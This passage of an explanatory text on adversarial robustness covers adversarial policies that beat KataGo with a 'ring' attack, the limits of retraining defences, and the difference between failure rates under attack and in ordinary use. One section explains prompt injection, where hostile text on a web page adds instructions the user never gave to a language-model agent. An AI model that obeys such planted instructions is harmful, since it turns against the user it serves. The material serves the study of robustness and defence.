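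### Go programs stronger than any human

The humanoids that Gleave and colleagues attacked were not very good at their games, so their weakness might have been due to a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network. The amount of search per move, counted in visits, affects how well it plays. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

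The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters or falsify the board. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An early version got KataGo, when KataGo played without search, to pass too soon and lose under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

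The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateur players. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the technique from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

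KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones survives only while it has liberties, the empty points next to it. A simple method of counting them would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training might never replace it with a correct one. A system can therefore perform well on average and still have a bad worst case. A rule that fails once in a thousand positions does little harm in training, but an opponent can learn to produce those positions on purpose.

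In Go, there is very strong evidence that excellent average play does not ensure good worst-case play. The moves were legal, KataGo saw the board correctly, and other players have reproduced the attack. It is less clear how far this applies to other systems, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. There is some further support from the fighting game Street Fighter, where *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newly trained opponent learned to win more than half its games against the policies from every training method tested. However, both games are contests in which an opponent can spend the whole game steering towards a weakness, and few warehouse robots face such an opponent.

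### Defences that stop only the known attack

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions that contained such rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against the defended programs. In the results below, each defended program used 65,536 visits.

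| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack, which differed in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. The program that went through nine rounds had learned to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds nearly every time, but the last adversary's variant still beat it. Another adversary found an entirely different weakness in a December 2023 version of KataGo. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against it at 512 visits.

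The transformer result is evidence against one part of the developer's explanation, that convolutional networks are at fault because they build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A shortage of ring positions in training remains a possible cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may not explore such positions.

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained separately from the nine rounds, won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Producing that collection would be difficult, because finding attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

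Retraining had similar results on the humanoid runner. It cut the original blocker's success rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new blocker then did at least as well as the first had. The new one lay down where the runner would trip over it. Retraining apparently stopped strange postures from disrupting the runner but left it vulnerable to a more ordinary obstacle. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost the ability to play against a normal blocker.

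Resistance to known attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can adapt. For disturbances that do not adapt, such as weather or a slippery floor, the evidence is mixed. Adversarial training made driving networks perform worse in autumn, but training ANYmal against a learned adversary helped it on wet and soft surfaces. Robustness probably extends to disturbances that resemble those in training, but the Go results show that resemblance is hard to judge, because two rings of stones that look alike to a person may pose quite different problems for the network.

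### Text as an observation

An agent built on a language model reads web pages, emails and files, and chooses its actions partly based on what they contain. Someone who can edit one of those pages can add an instruction that the user never gave. This fits the general form of an SA-MDP, because the added instruction changes what the agent observes but not its task or tools. Robots that run on language models are vulnerable in the same way if an intruder can insert an instruction into the messages between their programs.

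Text has no natural norm, because adding the word "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. An attack through text is most similar to a printed patch, since the attacker completely controls one part of the observation and has no control over the rest.

The consistency penalty does not carry over to agents that read web pages, because it trains a policy to act the same way for every observation in the permitted set. Such an agent's answers need to depend on what a page contains, but the page should not affect whose instructions the agent follows. No distance between two texts separates these two kinds of influence. The certificates fail for the same reason, since a proof that covers every small change to the wording would not cover a new sentence.

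The more general lessons may carry over. An agent that has handled thousands of ordinary pages safely could still fail on a page that an attacker kept rewriting until the attack worked, and a filter trained on known attacks could miss a reworded one. But results from Go programs and simulated robots only suggest this, and measuring a particular agent's failure rate requires testing that agent.

Such tests can use measures developed for Go. Tseng and colleagues assess whether a program makes game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and how much computing an attacker needs to train an adversary that beats it. Neither measure involves a norm, and they chose both to suit other AI agents as well. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the attacker's computing might be the number of attempts needed before a hostile page succeeds.

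### Failure rates in ordinary use

It is also a mistake to treat an attack's success rate as the failure rate in ordinary use. The ordinary failure rate is

Σ over conditions x of P(x) · P(failure | x)

where P(x) is how often condition x arises. An attack looks for conditions in which failure is likely and takes no account of P(x). KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to the adversary. Yet enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games is unlikely to run into it by accident. The Hopper policy likewise coped well with random noise of the same size as the attacks that ruined it.

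However, an attack can become more common after it is published, unlike a natural condition such as fog. Once the ring attack was public, people used it to beat several other Go programs.

If attackers target a share p of all runs, the overall failure rate is

(1 − p) · f₀ + p · f₁

where f₀ is the failure rate in ordinary runs and f₁ the rate under attack. Suppose a delivery robot fails on one ordinary trip in 10,000 and on 90% of trips under attack. If attackers target one trip in a million, they add about 0.9 failures per million trips to the 100 that would happen anyway, and engineers would do better to work on ordinary faults. If they target one trip in 1,000, they add about 900, and the attack becomes the main problem. The success rate under attack is the same in both cases.

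A search can still help engineers estimate the ordinary failure rate if they also measure how often the dangerous conditions occur. Suppose a search finds that a robot falls whenever its orientation error exceeds 3° during a sharp turn. If the robot's logs show that an error this large occurs during a sharp turn once in 10,000 hours, engineers can expect about one fall from this cause in that time. The estimate covers only the causes the search found, so the true rate may be higher.
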